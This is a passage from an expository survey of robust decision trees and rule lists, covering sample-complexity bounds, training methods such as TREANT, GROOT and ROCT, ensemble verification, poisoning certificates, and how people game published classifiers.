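| Heart disease | ordinary tree | 20.3 | 76% | 0.23 |
| | robust tree | 13.6 | 79% | 0.31 |
| | LCPA | 11.9 | 82% | 0.14 |
| | BBM-RS | 9.5 | 82% | 0.32 |
| Diabetes | ordinary tree | 31.2 | 74% | 0.08 |
| | robust tree | 27.9 | 73% | 0.08 |
| | LCPA | 6.0 | 76% | 0.09 |
| | BBM-RS | 2.1 | 65% | 0.15 |
| Spam | ordinary tree | 153.9 | 92% | 0.00 |
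| | robust tree | 72.3 | 87% | 0.04 |
| | LCPA | 29.5 | 88% | 0.02 |
| | BBM-RS | 5.6 | 79% | 0.05 |

BBM-RS gave the smallest model on nine of the 13 datasets and the most robust, alone or tied, on 11. Its accuracy was within three percentage points of the best method's on nine datasets. On the heart disease dataset, it did about as well as the best alternative on every measure, with a shorter model. These results support the claim that one model can be small, accurate and robust on favourable data.

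The overall results are less impressive than those counts suggest. BBM-RS was 20 points less accurate than the best method on a car-evaluation dataset and 13 points less accurate on spam. On diabetes, 65% of the examples are positive, so its 65% accuracy is no better than always answering "positive". Predictions are hard to flip when a model nearly always gives the same answer, which may explain part of its measured robustness there. On spam, larger shifts gave shorter and more robust scores but reduced accuracy.

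Six of the 11 robustness results were ties with the robust trees at exactly 0.50. Five of those came from datasets that contain only yes/no features, coded as 0 and 1. A tree puts its threshold halfway between the two values, so it automatically scores 0.50. But the smallest real change to a yes/no feature, such as whether an account's phone is verified, is 1, so a tree can score 0.50 even if a single flip defeats it. The results therefore do not conflict with the theorem of Hsu and colleagues on the fragility of rule lists, and they provide little evidence about robustness to an adversary who can flip features.

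### How many examples robust learning takes

Even if a robust rule exists, a developer still has to find it from examples. Yang and colleagues found that neural networks trained for robustness did much better on their training images than on new ones. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise stresses that robust classification depends heavily on the amount of training data. For rule lists, theorems describe how the amount of data needed grows with the adversary's budget ρ, the number of yes/no features the adversary can flip. These theorems assume that a prediction on an altered input is judged against the altered input's true label.

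Ordinary learning theory gives guarantees that hold for any distribution of the data. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that robust learning has no such guarantee for any nontrivial class of rules, even if the adversary can flip only one feature. Guarantees for robust learning therefore require some assumption about the distribution.

*Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* assumes that the distribution is log-Lipschitz, meaning that if two inputs differ in one feature, neither is more than α times as likely as the other. The uniform distribution satisfies this with α = 1. Independent features also satisfy the assumption, as long as none is almost always present or almost always absent. Weakly dependent features are allowed too.

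Under this assumption, rule lists that join at most k tests per condition are robustly learnable against log n flips, where n is the number of features. With 1,000 features and a base-two logarithm, that is about ten flips. The developer can use a standard learning algorithm but must train it to a much lower ordinary error. The proof concerns the inputs on which the learned and true lists disagree. If those inputs are rare enough, inputs within log n flips of them are also rare, so an adversary seldom starts close enough to reach one.

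The number of examples needed is polynomial in n, but the exponents in the proof can be very large. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* gives an exponent of order k·8^k(1 + α)^(2k²) for n. With two tests per condition and a uniform distribution, the exponent is about 33,000, ignoring the constant. For monotone lists, a restricted kind, it is of order k³(1 + α)², or 32 in the same case. Better proofs may lower these figures. The current bounds establish that learning is possible in principle, but developers cannot use them to decide how much data to collect.

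Any algorithm needs many more examples to learn when the adversary can flip more features. For an adversary that can flip ρ features, two possible rules might each require 2ρ features to be present, with none in common. If ρ = 10, a random input meets a given rule about once in a million times, so a sample of ordinary size contains only inputs that both rules reject, and the learner cannot tell which rule is correct. But a random input typically has about half of a rule's 20 features, and the adversary can often supply the rest with ten flips. That rule then accepts the altered input, while the other almost always rejects it.

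From this example, *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* derives that learning against an adversary with a budget of ρ flips takes at least about 2^(1.7ρ) examples, provided ρ is at least six and there are enough features. For ten flips the minimum is about 131,000 examples, and each further flip more than triples it. Without an adversary, the number of examples needed to learn such rules grows only in proportion to n. Rule lists can express all of these rules, so the same minimum applies to learning rule lists.

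Asking for more labels near the training examples does not remove this exponential sample requirement, according to *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*. An oracle does help if it checks whether the learned rule is correct everywhere within the adversary's budget and returns a counterexample when it is not. It makes robust learning possible for many classes of rules without any assumption about the distribution. If the oracle checks a smaller region than the adversary can reach, the guarantee no longer holds. A human testing team could play this role only if it found every error within the adversary's reach and knew the true label of each altered input.

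Parity rules are easier to learn robustly than rule lists, even though small trees cannot represent them. Under the log-Lipschitz assumption, a learner can recover the exact parity rule from a reasonable number of examples, and that rule classifies every altered input correctly. Whether a learner can find a robust rule therefore depends only partly on whether the data suit a readable tree.

### Data that an adversary helps to produce

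These assumptions are least plausible where people respond to the classifier. Spammers, for example, try to make their messages look like ordinary ones, which reduces separation. As expected, the spam data had the smallest separation and margin of the 13 datasets, while the mushroom data, where nothing adapts to the classifier, were perfectly linearly separable. But the spam data are only one dataset, and all of their features are numerical, which allows much smaller gaps than yes/no features do.

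In the account screener example, adaptation can make abusive and honest accounts harder to separate. Originally, two abusive accounts and eight honest ones were unverified and slow. If the 24 blocked abusers slow down, that group will contain 26 abusive accounts and the same eight honest ones. Separating the classes would then require deleting at least eight accounts from the group, instead of two.

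Deleting hard examples also makes data look safer than they are. If the service removed the ten accounts that the screener originally got wrong, message rate alone would separate the remaining 90 perfectly. But six of those ten are abusers the screener missed, the accounts the service most needs to understand.

The log-Lipschitz assumption is also demanding. It implies that each feature takes each of its two values with probability at least 1/(1 + α), so a keyword that appears in one message in 1,000 requires α to be at least 999. The exponent for monotone lists is then on the order of a million or more. The assumption also requires every combination of feature values to be possible. The COMPAS data violate this even without an adversary, because they have separate features for "under 21" and "under 23", and nobody can be under 21 without being under 23. Finally, the theorems assume that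 the adversary acts only after training, which is false for a service that retrains on last month's accounts if abusers have already shaped that data.

A more useful test for such a service would measure separation only on features that are hard to change. Suppose again that nobody can change whether a phone is verified. A rule that blocks every unverified account then classifies 84 of the 100 accounts correctly, even if abusers change their message rates. The original screener classifies only 66 correctly once the abusers slow down. But the simpler rule blocks 12 honest accounts instead of four, and its robustness depends on how hard it is for abusers to get a phone verified.

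## Training and verifying robust decision trees

Ordinary training looks for a tree that makes few errors on the examples as they stand. To get a robust tree, a developer has to look for one that makes few errors after an adversary has altered every example in the most damaging way the budget allows. With A(x) again standing for the altered versions of x that the adversary can submit, the developer wants the tree T that minimises

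Σ max [T(z) ≠ y].

The sum runs over the training examples x with their labels y, and the maximum runs over every z in A(x). The bracket equals 1 if the tree is wrong and 0 if it is right. Researchers call this a min-max problem because the developer minimises a total that the adversary maximises. Solving it seems to take a lot of computation, since each candidate tree would need a new search for the best attack on every example. Much of the research on robust trees is about avoiding that search.

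### Where to put a threshold

Suppose each input has one feature, and the adversary can move it by up to 0.1 in either direction. There are five training examples. A tree with a single split predicts label 0 at or below its threshold and label 1 above it.

| Example | Label | Range under attack | Split at 0.40 | Split at 0.47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.00 to 0.20 | right | right |
| 0.35 | 0 | 0.25 to 0.45 | wrong if attacked | right |
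| 0.45 | 1 | 0.35 to 0.55 | wrong if attacked | always wrong |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.50 to 0.70 | right | right |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.80 to 1.00 | right | right |

The split at 0.40 has a clean accuracy of 100% and a robust accuracy of 60%. At 0.47, both are 80%. An ordinary algorithm would choose 0.40, midway between the closest examples with different labels, but the adversary can push either of them across it. The split at 0.47 misclassifies the example at 0.45 even without an attack, but it puts the one at 0.35 out of the adversary's reach.

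### Scoring splits by their worst case

Finding the best possible tree is NP-hard even without an adversary, so most algorithms are greedy. They choose the best split for the root, then the best split for each branch, and never revise earlier splits.

Chen and colleagues changed how a greedy algorithm scores its splits. Only examples whose distance from a split's threshold is within the adversary's budget can change sides. They call these examples the ambiguity set, and a split's score is the worst one the adversary can produce by moving them. Each ambiguous example can go left or right, so 30 of them allow more than a billion arrangements. The fast version of the method therefore checks only four: no example moves, all the ambiguous ones go left, all go right, or all switch sides.

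In the five-example case, the ambiguity set for a split at 0.40 contains 0.35 and 0.45. If they switch sides, each leaf contains at least one example of each label, so the tree makes at least two errors however it labels the leaves. For a split at 0.47, the set contains only 0.45, and the worst arrangement gives one error. If the method scored splits by worst-case errors, it would prefer 0.47. Chen and colleagues mostly use other measures of a split's quality, but they apply the same principle.

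In *Treant*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues raise two objections. First, four arrangements do not cover every attack, so the score can understate the damage. Second, the algorithm scores one split at a time, but the adversary attacks the finished tree, and a later split can create an attack that did not exist when the algorithm chose an earlier split.

### Attackers with rules and a budget

*Treant* proposes a method of the same name that starts from a more detailed description of the attacker, which the developer writes as a set of rules. Each rule names a feature, the values for which the rule applies, the change it allows, and how much of the attacker's total budget that change uses. The attacker can apply the rules repeatedly and in any order until the budget runs out.

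In the paper's wine quality experiment, the attacker can add up to 0.5 percentage points of alcohol to a wine below 11%, which uses 20 units of the attacker's budget. In the credit default experiment, the attacker can add up to 20,000 New Taiwan dollars to a credit limit below 200,000, which uses 10 units. For the account screener, a developer might deduct one unit for each cut of ten messages an hour and three units for verifying a phone. Such rules can cover changes that work in only one direction, which an ordinary distance cannot express. But the developer has to guess how many units each change should use, and Calzavara and colleagues chose their values mainly to test the models.

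For each candidate split, TREANT sorts the examples into those that always go left, those that always go right, and those that the attacker can send either way. It then chooses both leaf values together to minimise the total loss, counting each example that can go either way at the larger of its two possible losses. With a loss such as squared error, this problem is convex, so any local minimum is a global one, and a standard solver can find it without checking every combination of directions the attacker could choose.

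Seven examples in the *Treant* paper show why this is not enough. Their target values are −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2, and the attacker can move only the third one across the first split. An ordinary split gives a squared error of 2, which rises to 5 under attack. Choosing leaf values of −1.5 and 1.6 to account for the attacker reduces the loss under attack to 3.7. If the algorithm then splits the right-hand leaf on a feature that the attacker cannot change, the loss under attack rises to 3.75, because the attacker now does more damage by not moving the third example.

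TREANT prevents this by adding constraints as the tree grows. After a new split, the attack already assumed for each example must still be at least as damaging as any alternative. With these constraints, the second split lowers the loss to 3.

Calzavara and colleagues tested forests of up to 100 TREANT trees on four datasets. On census data, under attacks with the largest budget, the TREANT forest kept 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for Chen and colleagues' method. Always predicting the larger class would have scored about 75%. On the credit and malware data, the two methods were within one percentage point. Forests this large are not readable, so these results are only indirect evidence about single small trees.

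### Faster training with box-shaped attacks

TREANT is slow because it runs a numerical solver for every candidate split. GROOT (Vos and Verwer, 2020) assumes a simpler attacker who can change each feature only within its own limit, so the inputs the attacker can reach form a box around the original. GROOT scores splits by Gini impurity, a measure of how mixed the labels in each leaf are, and computes the worst-case impurity directly instead of searching for it. *The Search for Optimal Robust Classification Trees* (Demirören, 2025) reports that GROOT's training time grows in proportion to n log n for n examples, compared with n² for TREANT.

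A box limits each feature separately, so it cannot describe a budget that features share. If an attacker may change only one of ten yes/no features, the smallest box that contains every allowed change also includes changing all ten at once. A tree trained against that box may lose accuracy because it is trained to resist attacks that the attacker cannot carry out.

### Solving for the whole tree at once

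Greedy methods such as GROOT and TREANT can fail completely. If the label depends on whether two features are on the same side of their midpoints, no single split separates the labels at all, so these methods find no useful split, even though a tree of depth two would solve the problem.

Vos and Verwer (2022), in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, search for the best whole tree with a method called ROCT. It needs only one minimisation. An adversary can change a tree's answer only by sending the input to a different leaf, so the exact altered input does not matter, only which leaves it can reach. An input counts as wrong if any leaf it can reach has the wrong label. The problem becomes to minimise

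Σ [some leaf that x can reach has a label other than y].

The maximum over infinitely many altered inputs becomes an "or" over a few leaves. A solver can handle this "or" while it chooses the tree, without running a separate search for attacks.

The solver chooses a feature and a threshold for each node and a label for each leaf. For every example and node, one yes/no variable records whether the example can go left and another whether it can go right. Both can be true at once. For instance, if the split is at 0.40, an example at 0.35 that can be perturbed to anywhere between 0.25 and 0.45 can go either way. If an example can take every step on the path to a leaf with the wrong label, a constraint marks it as an error. The solver minimises the number of errors.

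Vos and Verwer wrote the problem both as a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers, and as a maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT) problem, in which the solver meets as many optional logical conditions as it can without breaking the compulsory ones. Existing solvers accept both forms.

### A limit that no classifier can beat

A low robust score may be the fault of the data, not the tree. Vos and Verwer describe how to calculate the highest robust accuracy that any classifier could achieve on a set of examples:

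1. Link two examples if they have different labels and the adversary can turn both into the same input. No classifier can be robust on both.
2. Choose as many links as possible without using any example twice. This is a maximum matching.
3. Count the chosen links. Each one forces at least one error, and no two share an example, so every classifier makes at least that many errors.

In the five-example case, an adversary can turn two examples into the same input if they are at most 0.2 apart. The only such pair with different labels is 0.35 and 0.45, so the matching has one link. Every classifier, including a larger tree or a neural network, therefore gets at least one of the five examples wrong under attack, and robust accuracy cannot exceed 80%. The split at 0.47 reaches that limit.

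Some classifier always reaches the limit, though it may be too large to read. This is because the number of links in the matching equals the smallest number of examples whose removal leaves no linked pairs (König's theorem). The remaining examples are separated in the sense of the previous section, so a classifier can be robust on all of them.

The calculation also applies to the account screener. If any account can change one of its two yes/no features, any honest account and any abusive one can end up looking the same. All 30 abusers can therefore pair off with honest accounts, which limits accuracy under these changes to 70%. Allowing everyone already achieves that, so no training method can do better unless the service adds features.

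If only abusers adapt, the largest matching has 18 pairs. Twelve of the fast, unverified abusers pair with the 12 unverified honest accounts, and the six abusers who are verified or slow pair with verified honest accounts. The limit is then 82%, well above the screener's 66%, and a short rule list reaches it:

1. If the account sends more than 50 messages an hour, block it.
2. Otherwise, if it has a verified phone, allow it.
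3. Default: block.

The 24 abusers who are fast and unverified now need two changes instead of one to get through. The new list is as easy to read as the old one, but it blocks 12 honest accounts instead of four. If abusers can make both changes, its accuracy drops to 58%, which is worse than allowing everyone.

Vos and Verwer used the limit to choose budgets for their experiments, because earlier papers had chosen theirs arbitrarily. A budget of 0.1 had no effect on the limit for the cylinder-bands dataset, but on blood-donation data it made it impossible to do better than always giving the same answer. Budgets at either extreme are of little use for comparing training methods.

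### How much exact training gains

Vos and Verwer compared six versions of ROCT with GROOT and TREANT on eight datasets, with three budgets per dataset and 30 minutes of training per run. The best version started from GROOT's tree and tried to improve it. It averaged 73.5% robust accuracy on unseen data and had the best or joint-best score in 17 of the 24 settings. Averages for the eight methods ranged from 69.2% to 73.5%. Time-outs lowered TREANT's average because each one was scored as a constant prediction.

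Proving that a tree is optimal is harder than finding a good one. ROCT proved optimality for trees of depth two on six of the eight datasets, and for a few trees as deep as four. All but one of GROOT's trees reached at least 92% of these optimal trees' robust accuracy on the training data, and the exception reached about 87%. GROOT doesn't guarantee results this close to optimal, but it usually seems to achieve them on ordinary data.

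Exact training has since become much faster for very small trees. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Demirören replaced the general-purpose solver with a search designed for robust trees, and proved that it needs to consider only thresholds equal to an example's value plus the budget, half as many as ROCT considers. In the five-example case, these thresholds are 0.20, 0.45, 0.55, 0.70 and 1.00, and a split at 0.45 is as robust as one at 0.47.

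Robust trees remain harder to optimise than ordinary ones. In an ordinary tree, each example goes to one side of the root, so an algorithm can optimise the two sides separately and reuse its results. In a robust tree, an attacker can push an example near the root's threshold to either side, and the example counts as an error if either side misclassifies it, so the algorithm can't optimise the sides separately.

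The table shows one budget for each of five datasets. All trees have depth two, and accuracies are robust accuracies on the training data. The fourth column gives the share of the larger class, which is the accuracy of always predicting that class. ROCT's times are for a MaxSAT version, the faster of the two that Demirören tested.

| Dataset | Examples | Budget | Constant answer | GROOT | Optimal tree | ROCT time | New search time |
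|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 683 | 0.28 | 65.0% | 84.4% | 86.8% | 5 s | under 1 s |
| Banknotes | 1,372 | 0.07 | 55.5% | 71.8% | 78.9% | 456 s | 2 s |
| Diabetes | 768 | 0.09 | 65.1% | 66.0% | 66.1% | 987 s | 13 s |
| Ionosphere | 351 | 0.20 | 64.1% | 77.9% | 77.9% | 424 s | 41 s |
| Wine | 6,497 | 0.03 | 63.3% | 58.6% | 65.8% | over 1,800 s | 682 s |

Across the 24 combinations of dataset and budget, the MaxSAT version of ROCT ran out of time on six and the integer-programming version on 21. The new search always finished within the 30-minute limit on a four-core machine with 8 GB of memory. But Demirören tested it only on trees of depth two, which have at most four leaves, and datasets with many features slowed it down.

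On the training data, the optimal trees averaged 73.3%, compared with 70.9% for GROOT and about 66% for a constant prediction. Differences on individual datasets can matter more than the average. On the wine dataset, for example, GROOT's tree did worse than a constant prediction.

On unseen data, the lead over GROOT shrank to about 1.5 points (73.0% against 71.5%). ROCT's MaxSAT version scored 73.4%, even though it had not always proved its trees optimal. Proving a tree optimal on the training data therefore had no visible benefit on new inputs. Such a proof may be mainly useful for showing developers how much accuracy a greedy method loses.

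### Checking one tree, and checking many

After training a tree, we can check exactly which inputs it is robust on. The conditions on the path to a leaf define a box containing every input that reaches the leaf. Calzavara and colleagues describe a verifier that calculates the smallest change that would move a given input into each leaf's box. The tree is robust on that input if it classifies the input correctly and reaching any leaf with a wrong label would take a larger change than the attacker's budget allows.

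With the split at 0.47, the example at 0.60 would have to move by 0.13 to reach the wrong leaf, so it is safe at a budget of 0.1. This proof covers every permitted change. The check takes time proportional to the number of nodes, and a person can do it by hand for a tree with four leaves.

Verification becomes much harder when several trees vote. In one example from Calzavara and colleagues, three trees vote on an input whose first feature is 11, and the adversary can shift that feature by up to 2. One tree gives the wrong answer if the feature falls to 10 or below, and another if it rises above 12. The adversary can fool either tree but cannot raise and lower the same feature at once, so the majority is always right, which checking the trees one by one would not show.

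In general, a verifier has to consider how attacks on different trees combine. Verification is NP-complete for ensembles, and it remains hard even if every tree has only one split.

In *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara and colleagues restore fast verification by requiring the ensemble to be "large-spread". If two trees test the same feature, their thresholds must be more than twice the budget apart. No permitted change to a feature can then cross thresholds in two trees, so attacks on different trees use different features and never conflict. The verifier finds the smallest attack on each tree, selects just enough of the smallest ones to fool a majority of trees, and checks whether their combined size fits the budget. The combined size is the sum of the individual sizes if the budget limits the number of changed features, or their maximum if it limits the largest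 change to any feature.

To train such an ensemble, they start with an ordinary random forest, select trees that conflict as little as possible, and move the remaining thresholds apart. In most of their experiments, this lowered clean accuracy by at most three percentage points. The table shows the results for 101 trees at the largest budget for each dataset, including the two largest losses.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, large-spread | Robust accuracy, ordinary | Robust accuracy, large-spread |
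|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 2 or 6 | 99% | 99% | 62% to 72% | 94% |
| Clothing images | 96% | 92% | 50% to 52% | 89% |
| Malware | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| Web spam | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |

The ranges appear where the verifier for ordinary forests could not return a result for every input within one second. On the handwritten digits, it still had no result for 166 inputs after ten minutes on each. With a limit of two minutes per input, it took 22,220 seconds for the whole test set. Calzavara and colleagues' verifier returned a result for every input in 129 seconds for the large-spread ensemble.

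The restriction is a good trade-off for the digits but a poor one for web spam, where it lowered clean accuracy by nine points and raised robust accuracy by one. Neither ensemble is readable, since 101 trees of depth six can have more than 6,000 leaves. A developer who can manage with one small tree can verify it exactly without restricting its thresholds.

### Training costs for larger models

In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) measured how long ensembles take to train and verify on six datasets. They tuned every method for both clean and robust accuracy and allowed each one 48 hours per dataset. The table gives median results for three of the datasets. "Robust boosting" here means a method that adds many small trees together and has a provable guarantee. Training times exclude tuning.

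| Dataset | Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | ordinary forest | 92% | 83% | 0.15 s |
| | GROOT forest | 94% | 92% | 0.53 s |
| | TREANT forest | 91% | 88% | 2,905 s |
| | robust boosting | 92% | 90% | 36 s |
| German credit | ordinary forest | 73% | 70% | 0.04 s |
| | GROOT forest | 70% | 69% | 0.57 s |
| | TREANT forest | 69% | 66% | 1,443 s |
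| | robust boosting | 73% | 72% | 15 s |
| Card fraud | ordinary forest | 77% | 10% | 0.32 s |
| | GROOT forest | 77% | 76% | 2.5 s |
| | TREANT forest | – | – | out of time |
| | robust boosting | 78% | 78% | 2,823 s |

GROOT gives most of the available robustness in a few seconds of training. On the German credit data, tuning an ordinary forest's settings for robust accuracy worked just as well. Gerlach and colleagues set each attack budget to defeat about a tenth of an ordinary forest's correct answers, yet on the fraud data the ordinary forest lost nearly all of them. Its settings may have made it unusually fragile, so the benefit of robust training is probably smaller than this comparison suggests.

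For GROOT forests, verification took 10 to 100 times longer than training, which matters because a developer who tunes for robustness must verify every candidate model. Verification time grew roughly exponentially with the depth and number of trees. Boosted ensembles were easier to verify than forests, but the fastest ones to verify were among the least robust.

### When the adversary reaches the training data

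A tree trained to resist altered inputs has no special protection against an adversary who plants examples in the training data. A different kind of proof can show that a particular prediction would have been the same without the planted examples.

Suppose an adversary planted at most one of the five examples, and the algorithm puts its threshold midway between the two labels. Leaving out each example in turn gives every tree that clean data could have produced. The threshold moves to 0.275 without the example at 0.35 and to 0.475 without the one at 0.45, and otherwise stays at 0.40. All of these trees predict label 1 for an input at 0.80, so a planted example cannot have changed that prediction. An input at 0.42 gets label 1 from the actual tree but would get label 0 if the example at 0.45 was planted and left out, so no such guarantee is possible for it.

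Listing the possibilities soon becomes impractical, since there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten planted examples out of 1,000. A verifier can instead analyze many training sets at once. If a leaf contains 80 examples of label 1 and 20 of label 0, label 1 keeps its majority whichever ten examples are fake. It also keeps its majority if an insider changed up to ten labels, since the worst case is then 70 against 30.

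Splits are harder to handle than leaf labels. Leaving out a few training examples can change which split scores best, so the verifier has to follow every split that could score best. If all the resulting trees give the input the same label, the proof is complete. If the labels differ, the prediction may still be safe, because the verifier's approximation can include trees that no possible training set would produce. Each extra level multiplies the number of trees to follow, so the proof should be easier for shallow trees.

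### What happens to size and readability

Robust training often produces smaller trees, as it did in Moshkovitz and colleagues' experiments on heart disease, diabetes and spam. This makes sense because a split that separates a few nearby examples is of little use if the adversary can push them back across it. Each extra threshold can also let the adversary move other examples into a leaf with the wrong label. On some of Vos and Verwer's datasets, trees of depth one or two reached the matching limit on the training data, so deeper trees could not have been more robust on that data.

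Robust training also changes which features a tree uses. TREANT lets each path test an attackable feature only once, which shortens the explanation for each decision. On the wine data, its forest barely used residual sugar and volatile acidity, which the simulated attacker could alter, but still relied heavily on alcohol content. On the credit data, it barely used any attackable feature. A reviewer may welcome a model that ignores easily faked features but question why a credit model ignores recent repayments.

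Robust training can make a tree's thresholds harder to justify. Demirören gives the example of an insurer that covers a crash only if the driver's blood alcohol level was at or below the legal limit of 0.05. Many crashes involve drivers just above the limit, and a slightly altered reading would get them covered. A robust tree moves the threshold to 0.03. That tree is just as short, but it refuses cover to a driver at 0.04 who broke no law. Someone could follow the rule perfectly and still not understand why the threshold is 0.03, unless the insurer also published the perturbation budget it had trained against.

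## Publishing the rules: gaming and disclosure

Robust training prepares a decision tree for an adversary who wants it to be wrong, but most people who read a published rule only want to be accepted, and they will go to some trouble for that. Some of the changes they make help the service. For example, if the account screener wrongly rejects an honest account for being too fast, its owner might slow down to get in, which would correct the mistake.

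If slowing to 50 messages an hour had no drawback, the 24 blocked abusers and the four blocked honest users would all slow down. The screener would then allow all 100 accounts and classify 70 of them correctly. The earlier figure of 66% included only the abusers' response.

### A game between the service and its users

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, start from the finding that children do better at school if their parents own many books. If a school used this to choose its students, parents could fill an attic with unread books. The purchase would change the feature but not the child. The paper models this behaviour as a game:

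1. The service publishes a classifier f, which gives +1 for "accept" and −1 for "reject". The service knows what each change costs people and has some correctly labelled examples.
2. Each person sees f and moves from their original features x to the features y that maximise f(y) − c(x, y), where c(x, y) is the cost of the change.
3. The service's score is the share of people whose final decision matches the correct label for their original features.

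Acceptance raises a person's payoff by 2, from −1 to +1, so people change their features only if doing so gets them accepted and costs less than 2.

For the account screener, suppose that a user gains 1 by being allowed, loses 0.02 for each message an hour they give up, and would lose at least 1 by getting a verified phone. The table shows how four unverified users respond to two published thresholds.

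| User | Threshold of 50 | Threshold of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Abuser at 80 | slows to 50 for 0.60, gets in | would have to pay 1.02, stays at 80, blocked |
| Abuser at 70 | slows to 50 for 0.40, gets in | slows to 29 for 0.82, gets in |
| Honest user at 45 | gets in without changing | slows to 29 for 0.32, gets in |
| Honest user at 20 | gets in without changing | gets in without changing |

The lower threshold keeps out the abuser at 80, but the honest user at 45 now has to send fewer messages to get in. Users will give up at most 49 messages, because the fiftieth brings the cost to 1. A threshold of t therefore lets in everyone whose original rate was at most t + 49.

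The service can use this to undo the gaming completely. If it publishes a threshold of 1, a user at 50 slows down at a cost of 0.98, but a user at 51 doesn't, because the cost would be 1.00. The screener then makes the same decisions it originally made on unaltered accounts, and its accuracy returns to 90%. But the honest user at 45 now has to slow down, at a cost of 0.88, to get a decision that used to require no change.

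This also depends on verified phones being expensive. If one cost 0.30, every unverified user could get in for that price, whatever the threshold. Even the honest user at 45 would rather buy a phone than slow to 29.

### When the service can find the best rule to publish

Hardt and colleagues prove their main guarantee for separable costs. In the simplest case, a score g(x) measures how expensive it is to have features x, and moving from x to y costs max{0, g(y) − g(x)}. For message rates, g(x) is −0.02 times the rate, so slowing down costs money and speeding up is free.

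With such costs, the service needs to consider only thresholds on g. If it accepts one set of features, anyone with an equal or higher g can adopt those features at no cost, so the service loses nothing by accepting all these people directly. The algorithm tries each threshold that would change a decision on the training examples and counts the errors that would remain after everyone had responded. The service then publishes the threshold with the fewest errors.

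With enough examples, the result is very likely to be almost as accurate as the best rule the service could have published. This holds whatever the true rule is, even if it would be computationally hard to learn. The formula in the proof requires about 400,000 examples to come within ten percentage points of the best accuracy with 95% confidence, though such formulas usually overestimate the number needed. The best accuracy may itself be low. For example, if everyone can fake every useful feature without effort or expense, no published rule can do better than giving everyone the same answer.

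When costs are linear, the published rule is a weighted sum of features, like a risk score, but its weights come from the costs, and the examples determine only the threshold. The rule is simple to read, but readers can easily misinterpret its weights, because a large weight means that a feature is hard to fake, not that it predicts the outcome well.

Real costs are often more complicated. People may have several ways to get accepted, such as slowing down or buying a phone, and choose the cheapest. Hardt and colleagues extend their algorithm to this case, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of separable costs combined. For costs in general, getting very close to the best accuracy is NP-hard, even if the service knows everyone's correct label.

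They tested the algorithm on 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian site that recommends places. They used 15 features and set by hand how much changing each one would burden a spammer. They treated removing a link as a large burden, because a spam message may be useless to the spammer without its link, and adding words as a small one. They compared the resulting classifier with a linear support vector machine, a standard method that doesn't account for gaming.

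Simulated spammers then responded to each classifier. The team deliberately gave them different costs from those the algorithm had assumed. The algorithm's classifier was still more accurate than the standard one once there was a small amount of gaming, and a mixture of the two classifiers' weights often did better still. The experiment suggests that a service can tolerate errors in its cost estimates, but it does not test whether real spammers weigh costs and benefits as the model assumes.

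### The argument for secrecy

Companies often give gaming as a reason to keep their classifiers secret, particularly in credit scoring. Their argument has four steps:

1. People can game a rule only if they know it.
2. If the service does not publish its rule, people will not know it.
3. The classifier will therefore be as accurate in use as it was on unaltered data.
4. This accuracy is worth more than the benefits of publication, such as letting people check and contest decisions.

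Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016), in *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, propose a way to measure what secrecy would save. They define the price of transparency as

(designer's cost when the rule is public and people respond to it) / (designer's cost when nobody responds).

The designer's cost is some measure of error, so a price of 1 means that publishing the rule doesn't increase that error. The definition assumes that the designer allows for gaming when choosing the public rule. In the account example, the service can allow for it by publishing a threshold of 1. Its error rate is then 10% with or without gaming, so the price is 1. The honest user's cost of 0.88 doesn't affect the price, because the measure leaves out costs to users.

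The price can be much higher in other settings. In the model that Akyol and colleagues analyse, people report a number and want the designer to believe a biased version of it. They can misreport without penalty, but the designer knows how they misreport on average. The designer sorts people into groups and tries to minimise the squared error. Adding more groups brings the error towards zero when reports are honest, but some error always remains when they are biased. If the bias varies as much as the true values and is unrelated to them, the formula gives a price of about 3 for four groups and about 9 for eight.

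These figures show how much the designer would gain if secrecy stopped all gaming. Hardt and colleagues doubt that it does, because information about a classifier may leak and outsiders can often learn the rule from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of SCHUFA, the German credit-scoring system. A crowdsourced project tried to reverse-engineer SCHUFA's secret algorithm using data collected from the public.

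### Why small models are easy to learn

An outsider can learn a small model from few answers because there are few possible small models. Suppose the outsider knows that a service uses two rules and a default, and that each rule tests one of 20 yes/no features. A rule can test for either value of a feature and give either decision, so there are 80 possible rules and 80 × 80 × 2 = 12,800 possible rule lists.

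The outsider can predict each new decision by a majority vote among the lists that fit all the decisions so far. When the vote is wrong, so are at least half of those lists, and the outsider can discard them. After at most 13 wrong predictions, the outsider is left with either one list or several that agree on every case that comes up. Each extra rule in the list multiplies the number of possible lists by 80 but adds only about six wrong predictions to the maximum. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) starts from this method, which is called the halving algorithm.

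The limit of 13 applies to wrong predictions, not to the number of decisions the outsider has to watch. Someone who only watches may wait a long time for an informative case, and a condition that no user ever meets will stay hidden. Someone who can open test accounts can learn much faster by choosing informative cases, as in the earlier example, where about ten queries were enough to find the message threshold. A model with millions of parameters has so many possibilities that the same argument gives little assurance that an outsider would learn it quickly.

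### When hiding the rule costs more than publishing it

Ghalme and colleagues study a firm that trains a classifier with Hardt and colleagues' method, which accounts for gaming, but keeps the classifier secret. People estimate the classifier from other people's outcomes and respond to their estimate. Ghalme and colleagues define the "price of opacity" as the firm's error rate when the classifier is secret minus its error rate when the same classifier is published.

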